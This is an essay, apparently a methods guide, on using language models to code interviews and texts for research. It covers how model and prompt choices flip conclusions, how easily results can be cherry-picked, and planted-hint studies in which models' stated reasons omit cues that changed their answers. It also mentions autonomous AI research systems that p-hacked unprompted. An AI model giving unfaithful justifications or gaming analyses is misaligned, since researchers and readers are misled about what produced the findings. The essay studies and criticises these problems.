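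The effect was positive and statistically significant with every model's scores, but it ranged from 0.19 for Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 for Gemma-3-27B. A school district weighing the programme's cost would care about that difference. Agreement with the human raters did not show which estimate to trust. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated most highly with the human raters' scores (0.73), yet Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.65, gave an estimate closer to the original.

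The second study examined economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. The original researchers found that reports were more likely to credit Russian officials with good news than to blame them for bad news, a difference of about 0.24 in probability. Some models reproduced this finding, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B produced the opposite result. Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose estimates of the difference had opposite signs, coded half of the news fragments differently.

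The original labels came from crowd workers, so 0.24 may not be the true value. But the models contradicted one another, so they cannot all be right. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human result in the literacy trial but reversed the human result in the news study, so a model's success on someone else's project is not a good reason to choose it.

### How often an honest analyst would be wrong

Two studies cannot show how common such reversals are, but in *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this. They collected 37 coding tasks from 21 social science datasets of texts such as tweets, news articles, party manifestos and open survey answers. They had 18 models code the texts with five to seven plausible prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, first with the human labels and then with each model's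 labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for reaching a wrong conclusion because of how someone configured the model, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. The term comes from "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant.

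The accidental risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion when an analyst picks one reasonable configuration. It was about 31% for the strongest models and about 50% for the smallest. (These figures are from the revised version of October 2025. A table of advice near the end of the paper gives 27% and 47%, which do not match its results.)

| Source of the labels | False positives | False negatives | Wrong sign | Overall risk |
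|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant difference and hypotheses where they did not. As the last row shows, the smallest models did hardly better than labels assigned at random.

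The overall risk does not include errors in the size of an effect, which were very common. Even when a model's labels gave a significant result in the right direction, the estimated difference was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the difference in the human labels.

To get the 31%, Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual significance threshold, *p* = 0.05, from the human result. A move from 0.06 to 0.04 therefore counts as a false positive, although the two results are almost the same. Errors were most common near the threshold, where the false positive rate was close to 70%, but they also occurred well away from it. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rate may be lower now. In the test with peer reviews, the five newest models, released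 in April and May 2026, never labelled more than 2% of the reviews as AI-written in any configuration that gave valid output. But this was only one task, and Reiter and colleagues still found large differences in a set of models that included GPT-5.4.

On one task, some configurations led to the wrong conclusion half the time despite a high F1 score of 0.93. The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology, factual claims and the framing of issues.

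Baumann and colleagues then ran a regression to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion. It explained only 15.4% of the variation. Of that explained variation, 57% came from whether there was a significant difference to begin with, 21% from task characteristics, 8% from model performance and less than 1% from prompt choices. Task characteristics therefore accounted for about 3% of the total variation and model performance for about 1%.

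Despite the tiny figure for prompts, paraphrasing a prompt can change the conclusion, which makes deliberate manipulation easy. The regression included only two features of a prompt: whether it contained worked examples and whether it was detailed or brief. A better prompt can also improve accuracy, which the regression counts under model performance. The result means that an analyst cannot make a conclusion safe just by adding detail and examples.

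### How easily someone could cheat

To study deliberate manipulation, Baumann and colleagues checked whether at least one of their configurations would produce a chosen wrong result. Where the human labels showed no difference, some configuration produced a significant one for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where the human labels showed a difference, some configuration hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses and reversed it for 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, which a reviewer would find respectable, false positives were possible for 69.7% of hypotheses and false negatives for 68.1%.

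These percentages are high partly because there were 90 configurations (18 models with five prompts each). If each were independent and had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would produce a false positive 99% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹⁰). The 94.4% therefore shows how little protection readers have when an analyst can try 90 configurations in an afternoon and publish one, rather than how bad a typical configuration is.

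If an analyst chooses a model and prompt because they produce a particular result, that selection is hard to detect afterwards. Thomas and colleagues point out that anyone who reruns the published configuration may well get the published result. The selection can also happen without dishonesty, as when an analyst keeps revising the prompt until the findings "make sense". Thomas and colleagues also cite research in which autonomous AI research systems frequently p-hacked without human direction, which is a particular concern if one of these systems both writes the coding prompt and tests the hypothesis.

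### Whether human teams vary as much

Human coding also depends on the instructions. Reiter and colleagues compared their results with 44,900 human ratings of the same 3,000 tweets, which an earlier study had collected with five versions of the task. They used only the six model designs that, like the human versions, did not ask for confidence. For offensive language, the standard deviation between versions was 3.3 percentage points for the human estimates and 4.6 for the models' estimates, or 1.4 times as much. For hate speech, it was 2.7 for the human estimates and 5.1 for the models', or 1.9 times as much. These ratios are approximate because the human and model designs were not identical.

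People and models can also react differently to the same change in a coding task. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 points but raised the models' share by almost 3. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compares how crowd workers and five open models respond to the same changes in instructions. Both gave noticeably different answers when the set of labels changed, but typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected the people less than the models. Testing a codebook on human coders is therefore useful, but it does not show how a model will respond to it.

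An unclear codebook makes both human and model coders unreliable. In one of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, three doctoral students had to judge whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.27 with the first codebook and 0.64 with a clearer one. With the clearer codebook, several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 agreement with the students, although two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse. Disagreement among human coders also qualifies the 31% from Baumann and colleagues, who treated the human labels as correct and did not compare the models' conclusions with those of a second human team, which would also have reached different conclusions on some hypotheses.

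On this evidence, models vary more than people, but perhaps not by a huge margin once researchers have fixed the model and written a clear codebook. The bigger difference is that another attempt costs very little with a model. Baumann and colleagues note that someone could in theory engage in "annotator hacking" by recruiting people selectively or adjusting their instructions, but hiring and training one team after another is rarely practical.

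### Interview studies that report themes

The 31% does not apply to the many interview studies that contain no regressions. It depends on a significance threshold and on datasets of between 150 and about 10,000 texts. But a different configuration gives different codes, and this problem affects any report that relies on the codes.

The choice of model and prompt affects counts most. If one configuration assigns *Work* to 11 of 20 patients and another to 9, only the first result supports the claim that "most patients" described a clash. A large sample does not remove this problem. With 80,508 people, the sampling error in the percentages Anthropic published from its interviews is a fraction of a percentage point, so the choice of configuration could easily matter more. For the 3,000 tweets, Reiter and colleagues calculated a margin of error for offensive language of 1.5 percentage points from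 sampling alone and 12.8 once they included variation between runs, designs and models.

The four errors also have counterparts in written reports, which can include a theme the interviews do not support, omit one they do support, reverse a contrast between two groups of participants, or make a minor concern sound widespread. Themes that barely make it into the report are probably the least stable, much like statistical results with p-values near 0.05, but none of these studies tested whether they are.

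In reflexive thematic analysis, two different sets of themes are not evidence of an error. But unlike a researcher who changes their mind after rereading the interviews, one who presses "regenerate" until the list of themes looks good has chosen it without giving a reason grounded in the interviews. There is also no p-value that might make a reader suspicious.

### Comparing configurations

The basic check is to fix one configuration in advance, run several others on the same texts and report how much the finding changes.

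The analyst first develops the codebook and prompt on a small set of texts excluded from the final analysis. Fang and colleagues advise setting a target at this stage for how closely the model must agree with expert codes, based on what the study needs. The analyst then writes a dated record of the main configuration and the alternatives. The record should include the exact model version, the full prompt, the number of texts per request, whether the model has to state its confidence, and the temperature. It should also include the date of each run, because companies can change hosted models without notice.

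Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two designs for each candidate model, and more than two if the study will report a percentage. Yang and Wang recommend repeating the main analysis with several strong but distinct models. A sensible minimum for the clinic would be the main configuration, the same model with a reworded prompt, the same model with a different number of answers per request, and two models from other companies. The analyst must have been willing to publish results from any of these configurations, since a deliberately weak model only makes the spread look worse.

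What matters is how the finding changes, so the analyst should recalculate it for every configuration. Suppose the clinic gets these (invented) results for the share of patients with a work clash:

| Configuration | Born in the country | Born abroad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main: model A, one answer per request | 22% | 30% | +8 points |
| Model A, reworded prompt | 25% | 31% | +6 points |
| Model A, ten answers per request | 19% | 24% | +5 points |
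| Model B | 17% | 18% | +1 point |
| Model C | 28% | 26% | −2 points |

The gap looks reliable when the clinic uses only model A, but the clinic cannot tell which group has more clashes when it uses all three models. It should therefore publish the whole table instead of only the first row. A study that reports themes can use a similar table, with a row for each theme, a column for each configuration, and the number of participants who support the theme in each cell.

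Studies should also report failed runs. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which repeated a published text analysis with many models, found that one of them, a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, failed completely in 36 cases. Published studies rarely mention such failures. Leaving them out makes a method look more dependable than it is and makes it easy for an analyst to drop an unwelcome result.

The passages on which configurations disagree are worth reading because they often show where the codebook is unclear. If some remain ambiguous after the codebook is revised, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, with none of the ambiguous cases counted at the lower end and all of them counted at the upper end. If 15% of patients clearly describe a clash with work and another 10% might, the clinic would report 15% to 25%.

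Running several configurations does not stop a dishonest analyst from choosing which ones to report. Thomas and colleagues propose a stricter rule. The analyst publicly registers the whole procedure, including which future models would qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model that a company releases. Because that model does not exist yet at registration, nobody can tune the prompt to it. With four major providers, the median wait for a qualifying model would have been about ten days between August 2025 and May 2026.

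They tested the rule on two questions with known answers. One was the share of 2020 peer reviews written by AI, which should be zero. The other was whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be true about half the time. Configurations that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the food diaries.

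The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers counted a result as false if the model chose the second day for at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would do that about 31% of the time, so a result due to luck alone would disappear on the next model about 69% of the time. The test shows that the rule catches lucky results, but it is weaker evidence about prompts that push many models in the same direction.

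Agreement between configurations has the same weakness, because models can share an error. In the literacy trial, scores from all eight models showed a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, all below the human raters' 0.44. An analyst with only the models' scores could not have detected this gap.

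## What can be inspected of a model's reasoning, and whether that matters

The reasons a model gives for its codes usually read well, but they may not describe what produced the codes. This matters when two configurations give the same passage different codes and an analyst wants to know why, because asking the model seems to be the easiest way to find out. Many coding prompts, including the one by Ornelas and colleagues, require a justification for every code.

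### Three kinds of opacity

People who call a language model a "black box" may have any of three problems in mind.

Nobody can read a model's computation. A model calculates the probability of each possible next word through arithmetic on billions of numbers. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the diabetes clinic could print every step for the sentence about staying late on Friday, but the researchers could not learn from the printout why the model gave *Work* a higher probability than "no code".

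The model's explanation may also be unreliable. The model generates a justification the same way it generates a code, and nothing ensures that the justification matches the computation behind the code. If the code comes first, the justification is a likely continuation of text that already contains the code, but if the justification comes first, the code depends on it at least in part.

The third problem is that vendors withhold or change facts. A user may not know which version of a model answered, what hidden instructions the product added to the prompt, or which pages of an upload the model received. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) point out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* that companies cite security and trade secrets, so researchers cannot verify how a commercial model was built. Researchers are also to blame. The same paper cites a mapping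 study in which most publications left out essentials such as the model, its settings or the prompts.

Vendors and researchers could publish the missing facts immediately. That would not make the model's computation readable, and testing whether an explanation is reliable would still require an experiment.

### Planting a hint

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, they ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggests, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

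*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a black square as the hint. The square marked the right answer in a set of easy example questions, then marked a possibly wrong answer in the real question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the square in only 3% of the cases where it switched to the marked answer. Reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of thinking text before they answer, mentioned it more often, in 17% of such cases for a Qwen model, 25% for DeepSeek and 35% for Gemini.

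In the largest of these experiments, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, which was always wrong. Another said that the model itself had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The five hints that consisted of added text changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

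The models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's suggestion 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. The last figure is probably too low, because some answers change by chance and Young's method attributes every switch to the suggested answer to the hint. His sixth hint only reordered the options, yet 186 answers still switched to the target. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier answer" hint were also accidental, and the reasoning in those cases never mentioned the hint, the true rate would be about 50%.

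The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on the scoring method. The judge model put acknowledgement of the professor at 53.9%, while a second classifier, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor said", put it at 97.3%. The second classifier counted any mention, but the judge checked for signs that the reasoning depended on the professor. If the thinking text dismissed the professor's opinion and then arrived at the professor's answer, it would pass the phrase search and could fail with the judge.

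DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, although Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in an earlier experiment with the same six types of hint. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit and his judge more generous, and that the service he used may have updated the model in the meantime, which he could not rule out. Making a model's training data, code and weights public does not by itself make its explanations faithful. Two OLMo models in the test, for which all of these are public, scored 56.9% and 81.0%.

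Other researchers alter the reasoning instead of the question. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so a good result on exam questions can't be assumed to hold for interviews.

### What a column of justifications is worth

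An analyst who codes interviews seldom reads a model's thinking text. Many commercial products show only a summary of it or hide it entirely, and the analyst's spreadsheet records only the answer. Young searched both the thinking text and the answer for keywords related to the hint.

| Model | Thinking text mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
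| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful thinking text of all the models, but its answers showed almost none of that faithfulness. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that his prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask them to explain it, so short answers would probably leave out the reasoning.

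In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to pick the better of two texts and briefly justify the choice, a format very close to a coding table. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They gave each text an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels and left everything else unchanged.

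Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on the factual answers and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on the creative texts. Neither model ever mentioned the date in its justifications. On the factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned it 46% of the time and Qwen3-235B 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the creative texts, the two models mentioned it 0% and 5% of the time. These models are now old, and they were judging quality rather than coding interviews, so the rates may not hold for a coding project. But a label can clearly change a model's decision without being mentioned in the stated reason.

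This matters most for errors that affect some groups more than others. Suppose each of the clinic's transcripts has a header with the patient's country of birth, and several patients say "I had to sort things out at work first". A model might code this as *Work* for patients born abroad, on the grounds that the patient had to make arrangements with an employer, and leave it uncoded for the others, on the grounds that the patient does not describe a clash. Both justifications are reasonable, so a reader who checked them one by one could approve them all without noticing that the model was treating the two groups differently.

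*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint that influenced the answer. This is fair, since a short explanation has to leave things out, and the reason it gives may be real. But the influence it omits may be the one that matters most to an auditor.

The column is still useful because it shows the reader which words to check. If a justification cites "I'm the one staying late on Friday", the reader can judge whether those words support the code. To learn what influenced the model, the analyst has to change the input and run the coding again. Removing or swapping the headers shows whether they affected the codes. Deleting the cited words shows whether the code depended on them, although the model may still assign it because other words in the passage also support it.

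Another option is to have the model collect the evidence and assign the code in separate steps. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that cues about length and confidence changed models' verdicts and reasons even when the two summaries they compared were identical. It tests a procedure in which the model first writes notes with cited passages, then decides from those notes alone. The clinic could use one request to extract the relevant words and a second, containing only those words and the codebook, to assign the code. The header could not directly influence the second request, which would not include it, but it could still affect which words the model extracts in the first.

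Asking for reasons after the run is less reliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models choose between two chatbot replies, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one and asked them to elaborate. Nine models nearly always corrected the false claim if their original reasoning was still in the conversation. When the first answer had been only a label, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Coding tables often store only the label, so a model asked a week later why it coded a passage as *Work* may justify a code it never assigned.

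Whether a model keeps or changes its answer is also weak evidence. In Wu's test, when the user correctly stated the model's choice but objected to it, the median model of 13 gave way 91.4% of the time. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that, without such pressure, a model tended to keep an earlier answer shown as its own, but not one attributed to a different model. An analyst who has a model review its own codes should at least not tell the model where they came from.

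### Human coders and their audit trails

People are not much better at reporting their own reasons. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist.

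Wu also ran a version of his experiment with 50 people recruited online. They chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained why. Four times each, the page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen a reply that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, praised the swapped reply for its accurate information, although it wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet.

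These were brief judgements of unfamiliar text, and the page did not show the two replies side by side. People notice more swaps when they care about the subject. In studies that Wu cites, participants detected between a third and a half of the swaps when the topic was their own moral views. A researcher who has spent months with a set of interviews would probably notice even more, but it would be unwise to treat even that researcher's explanation as a record of what led them to assign a code.

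A human audit trail is valuable mostly because it records rule changes and disagreements, which are informative even if every reason the coders gave was a rationalisation. At the clinic, it might contain a dated memo in which a coder wonders whether "the nurse is lovely" is only politeness, a new rule that praise should not be coded as *Staff*, and a note that two coders disagreed about the Friday sentence. A reader can compare the coding before and after the new rule, and the disagreement shows that the definition of *Work* was unclear.

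Couto Teixeira and colleagues explain that such records matter so much in interpretive research because another team cannot repeat a study exactly. A study's credibility therefore rests on confirmability (whether others can trace the findings back to the data) and dependability (whether the process was consistent and documented). Couto Teixeira and colleagues conclude that generative AI, in its current opaque form, cannot meet these standards.

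Software can log every prompt and every output, which is more than any human team writes down. But even a complete log can lack decisions about how to code particular sentences, because in a fully automated run nobody reads them. A human coder, by contrast, might read a sentence about a nurse, notice a problem, and write a rule for coding praise.

### Whether the output counts as analysis

Some researchers object to automated analysis for reasons that have little to do with error rates. In the letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, Jowsey, Braun, Clarke, Lupton and Fine argue that reflexive thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke created, needs "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". They call AI "fundamentally incapable of genuinely making meaning from language" (quoted in Goh, 2026, *Qualitative researchers' AI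 rejection is based on identity, not reason*).

The argument is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Good reflexive analysts can arrive at different themes, so closely matching one analyst's themes does not validate a model's. A theme deserves attention because a person whose background and commitments are known thought it through and takes responsibility for it. Making a model's computation perfectly readable would not meet this objection, and neither would improving the model, because there would still be no such person behind the theme.

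*Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research* (2025) makes a more practical version of the argument, that language models favour the expected, while qualitative researchers are often looking for the awkward remark or the silence after a sensitive question. At the clinic, the invented cold might be such a detail.

The letter is less convincing when it rules out AI in every phase of reflexive work, including initial coding. Even if only a person can interpret an interview, that person might use a model to look for passages they overlooked. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues warn in *Beyond Binary Positions* (2026) that total rejection could isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere. Greenhalgh shares many of the letter's concerns but thinks the debate should be about epistemic authority, and distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people.

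Goh, who runs a company that sells AI software for qualitative research, agrees that the letter's ethical objections about energy use and badly paid workers deserve serious attention. But he argues that AI can provoke reflexivity without possessing it. His best example is a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions. A model counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, and the human analysts, who had dismissed it, had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning. This is a good reason for researchers to compare a model's codes with their own, but it doesn't support fully automated coding, which involves no human analysts who could reconsider their judgments.

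Nguyen and Welch (2026) argue in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis* that researchers mistake a chatbot's output for analysis. The best argument for their view is that a model can generate anything that commonly appears in a qualitative report, including themes, reasons and an account of the process, whether or not it did the corresponding work. The planted-hint experiments support this argument, since the models gave plausible reasons that left out the hints that had changed their answers.

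Nguyen and Welch also reject the idea that better prompts will solve the problem, writing that this "redirects undue accountability onto users" (quoted in Glessmer, 2025, *Currently reading Nguyen & Welch (2025)*). De Paoli comes close to doing so when he compares the Copilot experiment to squeezing twenty people into a one-seat go-cart and blames the driver. But users can't see a model's limits as easily as a driver can see how many seats a go-cart has.

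Nguyen and Welch go too far if they mean that nothing can improve. De Paoli quotes them as saying that the limitations come from the models' basic design and that neither technical progress nor larger scale can remove them. But training seems to make a large difference, at least to the reasons models state. In Young's experiment, two models of the same size, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

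### De Paoli's three replies

De Paoli takes his answer from Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. De Paoli likewise asks whether an artificial system can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He argues that nobody can observe understanding directly in other people either, and that if an analysis meets accepted standards, it is a "category mistake" to reject it for not being human. He wants to judge the researcher and the model working together, so his argument does not defend unsupervised runs.

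Judging by results is the right approach for deductive coding, but it requires a standard and preferably a judge who does not know which analysis is which. De Paoli had a standard but no such judge. In his rerun of the parenting interviews, he compared the model's themes with the published ones himself, mostly by their labels. He found counterparts for nine of the eleven themes in his table, and a later run added one about trauma. One of the nine pairs the practitioners' theme "Lack of insight" with "Professional Support Challenges", which a stricter judge might not accept. De Paoli calls these observations preliminary. He could make the comparison only because other researchers had already analysed the interviews by hand, and with new interviews an analyst would first need some expert coding. Reflexive work has no agreed standard, as the letter's argument implies.

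De Paoli also points out that people trust other systems they do not understand, such as aeroplanes. They have good reasons to, because regulators test aeroplanes, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and mechanics have to record the parts they replace. Aeroplane failures are also easy to notice, whereas a wrong code causes no visible failure, and a vendor can replace a model without telling anyone. The comparison supports trusting a coding system that somebody has tested on similar material, as long as it has not changed since.

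His third reply, that a step-by-step run leaves records, is largely right. After coding the interviews, his software compares the lists of codes in pairs and merges duplicates, which reduced the 273 codes to 84. It saves each merge along with the quotations, and can prompt the model to explain why two codes belong together. He also completes part of COREQ, a standard checklist for reporting interview studies, and enters "1 hybrid artificial system" as the number of coders.

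These records let a reader find mistakes. De Paoli asked the model for 14 sub-themes, but his table contains 16, and one of them, "Barriers to Effective Parenting", appears under two themes. Nobody could have spotted these mistakes from a finished report. But the records do not explain why they happened, and the model's reasons for merging codes are as uncertain as any other justification it generates.

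### Records to ask for

A reader who wants to judge an automated analysis should ask for the following records.

| Record | What a reader can check | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Every request, exactly as the analyst's software sent it | Whether a passage, header or translation error was in the input | That the vendor passed on all of it and added nothing |
| Model version, provider, settings and dates | Whether the analyst used one configuration throughout | That the vendor left the model unchanged |
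| All versions of the prompt and codebook, with dates | Whether the wording steered the model towards a finding | That the analyst recorded every trial |
| Raw outputs, including refusals and failed runs | What the analyst later edited or dropped | That the codes are correct |
| Links from each theme to its codes and passages | How many participants support the theme | That merged codes meant the same thing |
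| The model's justifications | Whether the cited words support the code | What caused the code |
| A log of what people read and changed | Which parts somebody checked | How carefully they checked |

Most chatbots cannot provide the first two records in full. An analyst who needs them can use an API, which lets a program send requests to the model and save them word for word. An analyst who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also keep the model file and show that it never changed. This removes the uncertainty about the vendor, but the model's computation is still just as unreadable.

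Researchers should also report what they used the model's coding for. *Uses and Misuses of Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* argues that researchers have no agreed way to decide whether such coding is an informal aid to thinking, a robustness check or a source of confirmation bias. If the clinic's researchers chose their themes first and then used a model to find supporting passages, a long list of matches would be little evidence for those themes. Only the dates on the prompts and memos would show that the themes came first.

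Missed passages are the hardest to find in these records, because a table of codes has no row for a sentence the model did not code, and no justification for leaving it out. The analyst should therefore have the software list every segment of every transcript, including those without a code, so that a reader can read a random sample of the uncoded segments.

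## Why people miss the errors: overreliance and the need for domain knowledge

People who check a model's codes often accept wrong ones because the codes look right or because checking them properly takes too long. Researchers call this overreliance. Experience reduces it but does not remove it, and the risk is greater in qualitative coding than in arithmetic.

### Why a wrong code looks right

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how well people catch different kinds of error. They showed 2,784 crowd workers in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them.

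The workers caught 82% of slips such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules appeared on every screen. In one table the figure was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of the workers accepted it. Each percentage is based on only one or two tables, but the pattern is what one would expect, since anyone can find a wrong digit by looking back at the table.

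Most wrong codes are conceptual errors. A reader can check a claim that 9 and 5 make 15 by adding them again, but nothing on the page shows that *Staff* is the wrong code for a sentence about a nurse. The model's justification may not help either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether the justifications of seven models help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger and better-trained models were much more accurate, but their justifications were no more useful to raters, and sometimes less. The raters were mainly language models, supplemented by a small human study.

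Reviewers often have no agreed answer to check a code against. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, subject experts agreed 93% of the time on texts that different models coded the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models coded differently. A reviewer who doubts a code can easily decide, sometimes correctly, that it is one of several defensible readings.

A table of codes has no rows for passages the model missed, so nothing prompts a reviewer working down the table to look for them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the term "omission errors" for cases where people fail to act because an automated system did not prompt them. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, a July 2026 study of teachers' messages to an AI platform, GPT-4o left 40.7% of messages uncoded, while human coders left 2.2%.

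### A passage that needs local knowledge

Suppose a patient at the diabetes clinic says this (invented):

> "I don't book anything that month. She'd only tell me off."

The model codes this as *Staff* and cites "She'd only tell me off". A reviewer who knows only the codebook would probably approve, because the patient seems to be complaining about a nurse and the quotation is genuine.

A reviewer from the patient's community might realise that "that month" is Ramadan. The patient plans to fast, expects the nurse to advise against it, and stays away to avoid refusing her. He is not complaining about her manner, and none of the clinic's three codes fits. If the clinic trusted the count for *Staff*, it might send its nurses on a communication course, but this patient needs an appointment before Ramadan to plan his meals and medication. The reviewer should still check this reading against the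 rest of the interview, because local knowledge can lead people to read too much into a remark.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), an AI tool proposed the category "Professional (dis)engagement" for a participant's account of their work. One coder rejected it because he judged that it misrepresented the participant's continuing commitment. He could do this because he had his own reading of the interview to compare it with.

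### Seeing the model's answer first

Reviewers who see a suggestion before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, which is called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using 20 labels that community workers had developed. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from a November 2023 version of GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted.

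Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had produced. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, even when the suggestions were marked as AI-generated.

The suggestions did not save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident and believed they understood the community better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers without suggestions, so they had not just stopped reading.

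Anchoring would have changed what an analyst reported. Without suggestions, the label for basing vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives. With text suggestions, it applied to 19 and tied for second.

Experts' coding also moved closer to the model's. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert coded one interview alone and another with suggestions from a January 2024 version of GPT-4. With the suggestions, their average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and their average speed more than doubled.

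| Expert | Agreement with GPT-4, alone | With suggestions | Words per minute, alone | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | Excluded (interrupted) | Excluded (interrupted) |

Results varied widely between experts. Expert 3 worked almost four times as fast with suggestions but agreed with GPT-4 hardly more than before, while Expert 1 sped up only a little. These numbers are rough, since they come from four people and different interviews, but all four experts' results changed in the same direction. The experts may have saved more time than the crowd workers because they could accept topics already marked on a long transcript, while the crowd workers had to answer a separate question for every theme.

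Moving towards the model's answer can be an improvement, because a suggestion can remind people of a label they overlooked, so researchers need a task with known answers to measure the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy among inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Accuracy fell less among very experienced readers, but still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

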